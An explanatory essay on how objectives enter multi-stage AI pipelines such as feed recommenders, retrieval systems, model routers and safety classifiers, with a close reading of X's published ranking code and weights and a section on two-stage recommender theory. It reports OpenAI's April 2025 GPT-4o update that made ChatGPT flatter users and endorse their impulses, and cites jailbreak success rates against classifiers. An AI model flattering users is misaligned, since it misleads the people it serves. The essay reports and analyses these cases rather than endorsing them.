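# Where objectives enter multi-stage AI pipelines, and how to audit each stage

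## What a multi-stage pipeline is and where objectives get in

A multi-stage AI pipeline is a product whose output comes from several models, tools and rules that pass results to one another. Search engines, social media feeds, customer-service assistants and coding agents are often built this way. Each stage has its own input and output, but the user sees only the output of the last one. A stage may be a large trained model or a few lines of hand-written code.

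Researchers also call such a product a compound AI system. In *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, Chen, Ye and Wang (2026) trace the term to a 2024 post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group by Zaharia and colleagues, who had noticed that better results increasingly came from systems built around language models rather than from a model alone. According to *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), they define a compound AI system as any system that tackles an AI task with multiple interacting components. Multi-agent systems, language model pipelines and language model programs are related terms for many of the same systems.

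The definition is loose, since nearly every neural network has interacting parts. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, distinguish single models from compound systems by how they are trained. A single model, however many parts it has, gets all its parameters from one training run, while a compound system has parts that were trained separately or not trained at all. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program with one network for choosing moves and another for judging positions, is a compound system. So is a chatbot whose developers rewrite each question into a better prompt before the language model receives it, because the rewriting happens outside the training run.

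Inside a single model, backpropagation can use an error measured at the output to adjust every layer towards the same target. It needs every step to be a smooth mathematical function, so it can't pass through a search index, a database call or an if-statement. The builders of a pipeline therefore have to give each stage its own target. The stage objective is whatever they trained, tuned or wrote that stage to achieve. The system objective is what they want from the whole pipeline, judged on its final output, and nothing guarantees that the stage objectives match it.

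### The usual stages

YouTube's recommender is an early published case at large scale. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one model that generates candidates and another that ranks them, a split which the paper already calls classic. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the fuller sequence that most large feeds follow. Automated moderation filters first remove forbidden items. Candidate generation, also called retrieval, then narrows a pool of possibly millions of items to about 500 that could plausibly interest the user. A ranker scores and sorts them. A reranker then adjusts the order, for example so that one political story does not fill the screen. In document search, "reranker" usually means a more compute-intensive model that reorders a short list by relevance, but it runs at the same point in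 the pipeline.

Products built around a language model begin in much the same way. In retrieval-augmented generation, as Chen and colleagues describe it, software cuts documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also turns the user's question into a vector, picks the k chunks whose vectors are closest to it in direction, and sends them to the language model along with the question.

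Some products add a router, a stage that decides which model handles a request. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, a product post of November 2026, describes a router that first discards the models that cannot serve the request (because they cannot read images, say), then ranks the rest for that prompt. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and chooses each step based on the last result. One agent task can call a model dozens of times, so a single request may pass through a router many times. Filtering classifiers, models that sort text into allowed and forbidden, can be placed at the start or end of the pipeline.

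A layer of ordinary code runs between all these. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls it control logic. It determines which component processes an input, what context that component receives and how the results combine. This layer is easy to leave out of a diagram, and an auditor who omits it may miss the stage where an objective entered.

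### Why companies build products this way

The simplest reason to use several stages is speed. Suppose a good ranker needs ten milliseconds per item. Scoring a million items one after another would take nearly three hours, while scoring 500 would take five seconds, or a fraction of a second on parallel hardware. So engineers use a fast, crude model to discard almost everything and run the slower, better model only on what remains. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes this cascade, in which each stage uses more compute per item and processes fewer items than the one before. It notes that the first stage limits recall, the share of relevant documents that the system finds. No later model can recover a document that the first stage misses.

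Routers apply the same reasoning to models instead of documents to save money, and they can also improve results. *LLMRouter* (2026), a comparison of routing methods, found that sending every query to the largest model cost the most and gave only mediocre results, because smaller models solved many of the queries that the largest one got wrong.

A pipeline also lets one team retrain the ranker while another rebuilds the search index, and each can measure its own progress. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that most existing research optimises individual stages independently, and that attempts at joint optimisation are more recent. *When Rerankers Work Together* (2026) keeps the stages separate by design, combining coarse scorers, rerankers and a final reader without a joint training objective. The stages affect one another only through the candidates and rankings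 they pass on.

That is convenient for engineers but makes outcomes harder to explain later. *PinEqualizer* (2026), which describes Pinterest's recommender, warns that earlier stages can limit the gains from improving ranking. A better ranker may show no benefit if earlier stages don't pass it the items it would have promoted.

### Where objectives enter

Most trained stages get their objective from a label, which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, and a loss, which is the formula that scores its errors. In a well-known case from American health care, health systems used a commercial tool to choose patients for a programme that gave extra care to people with complex medical needs. The tool predicted future medical spending. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits, found that Black patients were less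 likely to get a place than white patients who were just as sick, because unequal access to care had held their spending down. The tool could therefore predict spending accurately while the programme still picked the wrong patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model, because spending is a reliable, well-measured quantity.

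Feeds have a milder version of the problem. Many recommenders learn from watch time, which can favour long videos just for being long unless the label is corrected for length. *DADF* (2026) lists several methods that try to separate a viewer's interest from the length of the video.

Models that fill the same position in a pipeline can be trained with different losses, so swapping one for another can change the objective without changing the pipeline's structure. *OmniPreRank* (2026) surveys models for pre-ranking, a lightweight scoring step between candidate generation and the main ranker. One of them, COPR, is trained to reproduce the main ranker's ordering of advertisements by expected revenue, which takes bids into account. Another, LCRON, is trained to maximise the chance that the target items make it through every stage of the pipeline.

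Objectives also enter less visibly, through training data. Thorburn and colleagues report that some platforms train the candidate generator to imitate the full ranking model as closely as a much smaller model can. The smaller model then learns the ranker's objective, including its faults, although nobody wrote that objective into the retrieval stage. Language models learn partly from example answers written by people or other models, and whoever selects those examples decides what a good answer looks like. Records of past clicks are also limited because people can click only on what an earlier version of the product showed them.

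Weights come in where a stage has several predictions and needs one number. In the simplest form that Thorburn and colleagues describe, the score of a post is

score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share),

where each Pr is the predicted probability that this user will do this thing with this post. Take two posts, with made-up figures and sharing left aside. The first has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment; the second has 4% and 3%. With both weights at 1, the first post wins by 0.11 to 0.07. Raise the weight on comments to 10 and the second wins by 0.34 to 0.20. No model has changed and every prediction is as accurate as before. Platforms also use negative weights, for signs of disapproval, and terms that penalise probable spam or low-quality news. Some let an algorithm choose the weights so as to raise a single overriding metric such as retention, in which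 case the objective to look for is that metric.

Objectives also enter through weights during training, when several reward signals rate each answer and their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

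Cutoffs and quotas involve choices about objectives, though people tend to treat them as engineering settings. Setting a limit of 50 candidates means deciding how much to risk losing in exchange for speed. Quotas depend on someone's judgment of what a good list looks like. For example, YouTube has experimented with allowing at most n of every m recommended items to be within a set similarity distance of each other, which required someone to choose n, m and the distance.

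An objective is easiest to see when it enters through an explicit hand-written rule. Instagram's Explore page, for example, has applied a penalty to successive posts from the same author, which in effect makes variety an objective. Rules can also be hidden inside trained models. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes recommenders in which a neural network produces the score directly, so there is no formula of weights to inspect. But before training, someone sets rules that assign a value to each kind of past behaviour (a post, a like, a follow), and the network learns from those values.

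Prompts add objectives, written in ordinary prose, to those a model acquired in training. A language model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, can set its tone, scope and refusals, and developers can change it within minutes. OpenAI first tried to fix the flattering model with a new system prompt, which it said dealt with much of the harm but not all of it.

A router needs a rate of exchange between quality and money. *R2-Router* (2026) writes it out. The router predicts the quality Q that each model would reach at each cost C, then picks the pair with the highest value of

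S = (1 − λ) × Q − λ × C,

where λ is a number that the user sets. Suppose, with quality and cost both on a scale from 0 to 1, that a strong model scores 0.9 at a cost of 0.6 and a cheap one scores 0.7 at 0.1. With λ at 0.2 the strong model wins by 0.60 to 0.54. With λ at 0.5 the cheap one wins by 0.30 to 0.15. The switch comes at about 0.29, and a customer whose question lands on one side or the other will never know that the number exists.

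Commercial routers make the same trade-off between quality and cost easier to set; Microsoft's has modes for quality, cost and a balance of the two. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports on a router that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what the failed requests were about. The choice of routing method also depends on how much weight cost is given. In the tests of *LLMRouter*, one method ranked first on general language tasks when only quality counted and tenth of eleven at the most cost-sensitive setting.

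The last entry point is the metric that decides whether a change ships, which lies outside the running product. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update because its offline tests looked good and the users in a small A/B test (a trial that gives two groups different versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy, so those remarks were the only evidence against launching.

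Companies may remove a stage, as well as add one, because of a metric. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it gave ChatGPT a router, which raised the use of slower reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI later removed the router for free users, citing user feedback. According to the technology site The Decoder, a source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced daily active users, a key metric for the company, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. These models also cost more to run. If the source is right, OpenAI removed the router because of a metric it was not meant to improve. Moehring and colleagues think such metrics are important enough that platforms should have to disclose the ones they use to judge their product teams.

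### Stated and revealed objectives

Every stage has a stated objective, which appears in its documentation, configuration, training target or prompt. Published source code, such as the code for X's feed, also counts as a stated objective, because its effect depends on the data that runs through it. A stage also has a revealed objective, the one that best describes which items it actually keeps, promotes or blocks. The two can differ. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the April model still gave sycophantic answers.

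Inferring a stage's revealed objective from its behaviour takes care, because its output depends on its input. If a feed shows few new posts, the ranker may be pushing them down, or the retrieval stage may never fetch them. To tell which, Pinterest's engineers logged how much fresh and how much established content entered each stage, and how much of each got through. For "Related Pins", which appear beside a picture, retrieval returned fresh content at about the same rate as existing content, but most of the fresh items fell below the cutoff at ranking, so the team shifted its effort to ranking.

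New posts could do badly at Pinterest without anyone there wanting them to. A revealed objective is a description of a pattern in what a stage does, and more than one description may fit. A reranker that favours short pages might be responding to length, plain wording, or something else short pages have in common. The pattern also holds only for the kind of input the stage has been getting, so a change earlier in the pipeline can alter it even if the stage itself hasn't changed.

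### An invented example: the bank's help assistant

A small hypothetical pipeline makes these distinctions easier to keep track of. A bank's assistant answers customers' questions from the bank's own help pages in six stages.

| Stage | What it does | Stage objective | How the objective got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Compares the question with 10,000 help pages by text similarity and keeps 50 | Find pages that resemble the question | Similarity measure; cutoff |
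| Compliance rule | Drops pages older than 12 months | Keep outdated statements away from customers | Hand-written rule |
| Reranker | Orders the remaining pages and keeps five | Put first the pages that customers are likely to click | Label and training data (past clicks); cutoff |
| Router | Sends the request to a cheap or a costly model | Spend no more than the question needs | Cost target |
| Language model | Writes the answer | Follow the bank's written instructions | Prompt, on top of the model's own training |
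| Classifier | Blocks answers that it labels as financial advice | Keep the assistant from giving such advice | Label; blocking threshold |

The system objective, that the customer gets a correct and usable answer, does not appear in the table. Each stage uses a proxy for some part of it, and each proxy can differ from what it stands for. A page can share most of a question's words without answering it. A page's age is an unreliable guide to whether it is correct, because a fee can stay the same for three years or change within a month. People click on promising titles even when the pages then disappoint them. The router may underestimate what a question needs, and the classifier may mistake an explanation of overdraft charges for advice about borrowing.

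Suppose a customer asks whether the bank charges for card payments abroad, and the page with the answer is 14 months old. Search finds the page, but the compliance rule drops it. The reranker picks five of the remaining pages, including one about cash withdrawals abroad, which have a different fee. The language model writes a clear, courteous answer from that page, and the classifier finds no advice in the answer. The customer gets the wrong fee even though every stage has met its stated objective.

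### Three questions in one

If asked who is responsible for that answer, the bank's staff might seem to disagree because they are answering different questions.

A stage is causally responsible for an output if the output would have been different had that stage worked differently. The compliance rule made the difference only if, without it, the reranker would have included the old page in its five results and the language model would then have used it. If the reranker would have dropped the page anyway, switching off the rule alone changes nothing. Sometimes no single stage is responsible. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change in its April update had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model flatter users.

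Another question is which stage to change. That depends on cost, speed and side effects, and the best choice may not be the stage that caused the problem. OpenAI traced its problem to training, but it changed the system prompt first, late on a Sunday night, because that was quick. Restoring the previous model took about another day. In the health-care case, the best stage to change is the one that caused the problem, since predicting a more direct measure of need improves both accuracy and equity. The bank may have good reasons to keep its 12-month rule. It could instead have staff review ageing pages and reissue those that are still correct, which would leave all six stages unchanged.

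Only people and organisations can answer for the outcome. OpenAI wrote that launching the update had been the wrong call and that interpreting user feedback correctly was ultimately its own responsibility, even though the signal that helped cause the trouble came from users' clicks. The bank likewise owes its customer an explanation, whichever stage lost the page. Inside the bank, the compliance department wrote the rule, another team may have chosen clicks as the reranker's label, and some manager approved the assistant for release. How responsibility divides among them depends on who had authority over what, who knew of the risk, and what the contracts and the law require, and even a perfect causal account of the six stages would not settle those matters.

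## What published code and product documents reveal

An auditor outside a company has to start from what the company has published. X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have released code from its recommender. Since 2023 it has published parts of the system behind "For You", its default feed, and in August 2026 it added the weights the system gives to different kinds of user behaviour.

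### One post's path through the 2026 code

X's app draws candidate posts from two sources with different objectives. Thunder, a store of recent posts, supplies posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. Phoenix, X's machine-learning system, finds posts from other accounts. According to the README (introductory file) that X (2026) published with its May release, Phoenix matches vectors, as in retrieval-augmented generation, but with the user's profile and engagement history in place of a question. It therefore looks for posts that fit what the user has done before, whatever the reason for doing it.

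Before any candidate is scored, filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted words. Users' explicit wishes enter here as firm rules. The age limit instead reflects X's own preference for fresh material, and readers of the code disagree about what the limit is. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives 48 hours. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, finds different limits for different sources and describes a single figure as too broad.

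The ranking model, which is also part of Phoenix, predicts what this user would do with each remaining post. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that xAI released. The May README lists 15 predicted actions, from liking and replying to blocking and reporting, and JOPR counts about sixty predictions in August. The model receives the user's history and the post but no information about competing posts, so a post's score does not depend on the rest of the batch. Its objective is to predict behaviour accurately, and even perfect predictions would not determine which behaviour X wants.

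That choice enters in the next step, through a longer version of the weighted sum in the previous section. The sum gives positive weights to likes, replies and shares, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports.

JOPR finds five adjustments after the sum. The code squeezes posts with a negative total into a narrow band just above zero, where they rank below everything else. It can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place, which gives newcomers a chance. Then it reduces the scores of repeated authors. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. These figures fit the formula

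multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ,

where k is the number of posts by the same author that rank higher. The configuration file gives only a "decay" of 0.5 and a "floor" of 0.25, and someone who read those two numbers without the formula might think that the second post loses half its score.

The next adjustment multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. JOPR notes that the same multiplier applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow, so the objective favours original posts from followed accounts over everything else. Finally, a diversity step chooses a set from roughly the top 150 posts, balancing high scores against similarity.

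The code selects 50 posts and passes them to a separate visibility system, which can show a post, put it behind a warning or drop it. Because the feed has room for only 35, dropped posts leave no gaps. The system skips 26 of its checks when the user follows the post's author. Some spam classifiers are deliberately broad and also flag innocent posts, and X tolerates such mistakes more readily for strangers' posts than for posts the user asked to receive. The flooded-street post could therefore reach its author's followers but no strangers, with its ranking score unchanged, and the author might well blame the ranker. This stage also serves objectives besides safety. In the README of its older repository, X listed legal compliance, user trust and the protection of revenue among the aims of the visibility filters.

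The default ad module, which runs last, separates posts that are suitable next to an ad from those that aren't, and it can move ordinary posts so that ads appear only beside suitable ones. Advertisers' interests can therefore change the order of unpaid posts after the ranker has finished.

Refreshing the feed can skip much of this process. The code stores up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes and reuses them if at least 500 are available, which saves computation. An auditor who changes something and reloads the feed immediately may see old scores.

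### Four releases

What outsiders could learn about X's objectives has depended heavily on the date.

| Release | Main additions | Weights on user actions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code for finding, ranking and filtering posts | Published in a separate repository |
| January 2026 | A new system built around the Grok-based model | Withheld |
| May 2026 | A runnable pipeline with a small trained model, content classifiers, ad placement | Still without production values |
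| August 2026 | Production ranking and training code, visibility rules | Published |

The *Engagement Weight Calculator* shows that in 2023 Twitter's main repository contained a setting for each weight, with 0.0 as a placeholder. The real values were elsewhere. A table from PostEverywhere, a software vendor, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the author engages with, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* quotes an earlier reading by the data scientist Jeff Allen, in which a reply was worth 27 reposts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* mentions that the file had changed once since the release, which probably explains the difference.

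PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that on 10 January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish all the code that selects organic and advertising posts, and to repeat this every four weeks. The January release left out the weights "for security reasons". The next major update came in May, almost four months later. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), a walkthrough of the May code, found that the weights were runtime settings with no published values.

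The August release made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The release also included the algorithm's weights for user actions. Antipov, JOPR and Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, all give values from the repository, and they agree wherever they overlap. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a follow 4. Replies, quotes and shares by direct message each have a weight of 5, and copying the link has a weight of 20. Blocking the author has a weight of −31.2, "not interested" −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and a report −234.

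A reply had 27 times the weight of a like in the 2023 table and now has 10 times the weight. The comparison is rough because the weights now multiply predictions from a different model.

The August figures are already out of date. In December, Mick, an X user who follows each release with Claude's help, reported in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. Mick presents this as a rising penalty, and it has risen relative to copying a link, which still has a weight of 20. But the weight of a like has also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty has fallen from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. It is hard to tell much about an objective from one changed weight without comparing it with the others.

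### What the weights trade against each other

This example returns to the flooded street, with invented predictions for one user who follows the author. It uses the August weights and leaves the smaller terms out of the sum.

| Predicted behaviour | Prediction | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 6% | 0.5 | 0.0300 |
| Reply | 1% | 5 | 0.0500 |
| Repost | 1% | 1 | 0.0100 |
| Copy the link | 0.2% | 20 | 0.0400 |
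| Viewing time | 10 seconds | 0.004 per second | 0.0400 |
| "Not interested" | 0.1% | −43.2 | −0.0432 |
| Report | 0.005% | −234 | −0.0117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.1151** |

In this example, a like is thirty times as probable as a copied link but adds less to the score. If the user did not follow the author, the 0.75 factor would reduce the score to 0.0863. If the photograph were also the author's second post in the batch, the score would fall to 0.0539, less than half its original value.

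Suppose the author adds an angry caption about the mayor, and the predicted chances of a reply, a "not interested" response and a report all double. The reply term adds another 0.0500 to the score, but the two negative terms lower it by a further 0.0549, so the score for this user falls slightly, to 0.1102.

The angry version does score higher if the two people follow each other. In July X changed its code to favour posts between mutual followers. In *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, Hutchinson (2026) expected the change to help people see more from profiles they follow. The August code adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts between mutual followers, raising it from 5 to 20. The plain photograph then scores 0.2651 and the angry version 0.4102. As JOPR observes, X is boosting friends' posts that the model predicts the user will answer. The change barely raises the score of a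 friend's post that the user would enjoy without replying to it.

The size of a weight is also a poor guide to how much X values an action. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this viewer will take the action, not the number of people who have already liked or reported the post. After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. Antipov relays X's explanation that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect. Each weight therefore reflects both how much X values an action and how rare the action is. Separating the two would require measuring the typical predicted probability of each action on live traffic.

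Antipov also repeats X's assurance that mass reporting is not a simple way to suppress a post, because a report affects ranking only if the person reporting saw the post in the home feed. JOPR makes the more careful claim that the formula subtracts nothing for each report received, but coordinated reports could still influence model training or moderation.

### Has X removed its hand-written rules?

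X wrote in the May README, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." In machine learning, a feature is an input to a model, such as a count of an author's recent likes. X makes a narrower claim under its design decisions, that nobody engineers features by hand to judge whether content is relevant. This narrower claim may well be true. The ranking model learns relevance from users' histories, whereas the older system used many separately built signals, including a reputation score for each account.

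The claim about heuristics is much harder to defend. The same README lists ten filters before scoring and two after it, a penalty for repeated authors, an adjustment for accounts not followed and a module for placing ads. The August code adds the lift for small authors, the bonus for mutual followers and the diversity setting. Clips under ten seconds earn no credit for video viewing. Suggestions of accounts to follow go in slot 6 and surveys in slot 12. One filter removes certain posts from recommendations because of Brazilian electoral law. Some of these rules may have existed in May without being public, but the mutual-follower bonus arrived in July, so the August list does not prove that the claim was false when X wrote it. Still, an auditor who believed the claim and examined only the model would miss many of the places where objectives enter.

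The weights are heuristics too. A person or a tuning process outside the ranking model set them at 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like.

### The dispute over redaction

Critics made much the same complaint about the first two major releases. *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation* (Robison, April 2023) reported objections that the code lacked the data needed to understand it. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called the code released in January 2026 "redacted". He worried that such releases appear to allow an audit when no real audit is possible, and that more of the decision-making now happens inside neural networks that X's own engineers may not understand. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms,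 said that X had released the code to run the algorithm but not the model. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever rules surround it.

Musk argued that publishing would at least let people watch X struggle to improve a "dumb" algorithm, which no other social network allowed. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, made a stronger case in August, saying that outsiders could now see how the system assembles and filters a feed, run some of its parts themselves, and submit improvements for X to consider. People could also use the weights to game the feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute considered that risk in 2023 and did not accept it as an argument against transparency in principle, since platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it.

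The August release partly addresses the researchers' objection. Thickstun had complained that advice on going viral could not possibly follow from the January code, but some of that advice can now be checked because the weights are public. However, *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, lists what X still withholds: the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model, the prompts given to its content classifiers, the ad auction, the method for building a user's action history, and several severity cutoffs, which appear in the code as 9.99. Lazzaroni's point therefore stands that a model someone else trains with X's code will not be the same as X's.

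### Chat assistants

The makers of chat assistants publish little code, so an auditor has to rely on launch posts, safety reports and help pages, which tend to name a stage and its purpose but not its settings. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that ChatGPT's router considered the type and complexity of a conversation, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI was training the router on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct. Those signals can conflict, since people may prefer quick answers even if they are wrong more often. An outsider who doesn't know the weight of each signal is in roughly the same position as readers of X's January release.

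A safety classifier can also act as a router. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, describes safeguards that send some Claude Fable 5 requests to a weaker model. This limits what people can do with the stronger model's most dangerous abilities. But every classifier raises some false alarms, so a harmless question that resembles a dangerous one may get a weaker answer. An auditor needs a record of which model answered, because a complaint about Fable 5 could concern text that another model wrote.

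Anthropic's 2025 paper measured this kind of trade-off for what it calls constitutional classifiers, which the company trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model past its safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing required rose by 23.7%. These figures show what the company gave up for safety, at least at the threshold it tested.

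When companies publish their system prompts, these are easier to examine because they are the text the model receives. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI has published Grok's. A business that builds its own assistant on one of these models writes a different prompt and usually keeps it private.

Advertising adds an objective that users have particular reason to worry about. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what the assistant wrote. The following month Anthropic said Claude would remain free of ads. OpenAI's promise covers the ad system's influence on answers, but the conversation can still help select the ad. Advertising could also shape later answers without any ad entering a prompt, if a company considered ad revenue when choosing which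 model version to launch. A diagram of the running product would not show this slower influence. OpenAI said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, which would rule out part of this influence, but outsiders can't confirm that from a policy statement.

### What the documents leave open

X's code has a model predict replies. The model learned from data what makes a reply likely, and X has not published the learned parameters. If quarrels draw more replies than thanks do, a weight of 5 on replies will promote quarrels, even though the formula has no term for anger. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) covers research that reached this kind of conclusion about the feed, which can be established only by measuring the running product. The more of a pipeline a company moves into a single trained model, as the Chinese video platform Kuaishou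 did with OneRec, the less readers can learn from its code.

Running the published software does not close this gap. In *I Ran X's Open-Source Algorithm and Found 7 Variables Creators Can Control*, Zhu ran the small Phoenix model on 537,000 sports posts and compared the ranking from the demonstration weights with the order of a real feed. The rank correlation was −0.10, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This is weak evidence about X because the test used a miniature model and made-up weights, but it is a reason not to rely on the demonstration version to audit the feed.

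A repository also cannot prove what runs in production. In the 2023 system, X could set any weight to a value between −10,000 and 10,000 without deploying new code. The August repository contains finished features that are switched off, such as a mode that scores each post relative to the batch average. Some settings for small authors also vary between experimental groups, so two users may get different rules on the same day. In December, Mick found new labels for posts that fish for replies. X says predicted replies to these posts no longer count towards ranking, but the public code doesn't include the final switch that would put this into effect, which Mick guesses is on.

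Musk promised in July that independent auditors would confirm whether the live system matches the published code. IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (2026) reported at the time that X had named neither the auditors nor a procedure. In August, X began testing Under the Hood, a tool that lets some users download a summary of the visibility labels applied to their account and posts over the past month. The photographer of the flooded street could use it to learn that X had applied a spam label to the account or a post, but monthly totals would not show whether that label kept this post from strangers.

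## What mathematics says about good stages and bad systems

An auditor can learn from published code what each stage of a pipeline is for, but not whether good stages make a good product. Theorists have studied that question in simplified settings, mostly recommenders with two stages. They can determine whether good stages guarantee a good system, which would be hard to settle by testing products one at a time, but their results don't predict how a particular feed behaves.

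### Splitting the loss between two stages

*On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that recommends one item at a time. Each of several candidate generators, called nominators, puts forward one item from its own pool, and a ranker picks one of these candidates. Every item has an average reward for a given user, such as the chance of a click. Regret is the average reward of the best item in the catalogue minus that of the item the system recommended.

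Suppose the best item in the catalogue is worth 1, the best candidate to reach the ranker is worth 0.7, and the ranker picks one worth 0.6. The regret is 0.4. Candidate generation lost 0.3 of that by not passing on the best item. The ranker lost the other 0.1 by picking the wrong candidate. In general,

regret = (best item − best candidate) + (best candidate − recommended item).

The best candidate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The split therefore holds however the two stages work. Adding up each part over many recommendations gives each stage's share of the total.

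A stage can account for a large share of the regret without being a bad stage. Hron and colleagues built a recommendation task from Amazon product reviews in which about one item in ten earned a reward. With few candidate generators, most of the regret came from candidate generation. As they added more, most of it came from the ranker, although nobody had made the ranker worse. Even ten generators, each picking one item at random from a separate pool, would propose at least one rewarding item about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and in those cases any loss comes from the ranker.

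Interaction between stages helped in these experiments. The generators used only some of the item features, while the ranker used all of them, and the two-stage systems did much better than a single model limited to the generators' features. Testing the generators alone would have understated the full system's performance.

### A guarantee for the ranker but not for the generators

Suppose a ranker working alone provably keeps its total regret below some bound, even when an adversary who has seen every earlier round decides which items it must choose from. By Proposition 1, its share of the regret in a two-stage system stays below the same bound, because candidate generators can't pass on worse selections than that adversary could. Engineers can therefore train such a ranker as if it were the whole system. A ranker that has only scored well on typical lists has no such guarantee and may perform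 worse with a new candidate generator.

In Proposition 2, Hron and colleagues compare two common ways of training candidate generators. A generator can learn from all the feedback the product collects, which is the easy default, or only from feedback on items in its own pool, so that a small, fast model does not waste capacity on items it will never put forward. For each method, there is a case in which its average loss never shrinks to zero, however much data arrives, while the other method's does.

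The proof for the first method uses three items with average rewards of 1/4, 1/2 and 1. One generator's pool holds only item 1, so it always proposes it. The other generator chooses between items 2 and 3. Three numbers describe each item, but the generators have access to only two of them. The second generator scores each item with a weighted sum of those two numbers, using weights β₁ and β₂.

| Item | Visible features | Average reward | Score, trained on all items | Score, trained on own pool |
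|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −1 | 1/4 | −3/8 | −1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1 | 3/8 | 1 |

Training on all three items means choosing the weights that minimise the squared error

(1/4 + β₂)² + (1/2 − β₁)² + (1 − β₂)².

Setting β₁ to 1/2 removes the middle term. In the other two terms, item 3 fits perfectly when β₂ is 1 and item 1 when β₂ is −1/4, so the best compromise is halfway, at 3/8. Item 3 gets a score of 3/8 and loses to item 2, which scores 1/2. The ranker receives items 1 and 2 and correctly picks item 2, worth 1/2, although item 3 was in the catalogue and worth 1.

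Neither more data nor a better ranker would help. The generator already has the best fit its two features allow. The ranker could predict every reward exactly with all three features, but it never receives item 3. If the second generator trains only on its own pool, item 1 drops out of the sum, β₂ rises to 1 and item 3 is chosen.

Adding a fourth item reverses the result, so training the second generator on data about item 1, which it can never put forward, now helps instead of hurting. The rewards are now 3/4, 1, 1/6 and 7/8, and the second generator chooses among items 2, 3 and 4. Items 1 and 2 look identical to it, and item 4 looks like their opposite. Trained only on its own pool, it gives items 2, 3 and 4 scores of 1/16, 1/6 and −1/16, so it puts forward item 3, the worst of all. The ranker then chooses item 1 and earns 3/4. When the generator is trained on all four items, item 1's high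 reward raises item 2's score to 7/24, and the generator puts forward item 2, the best item.

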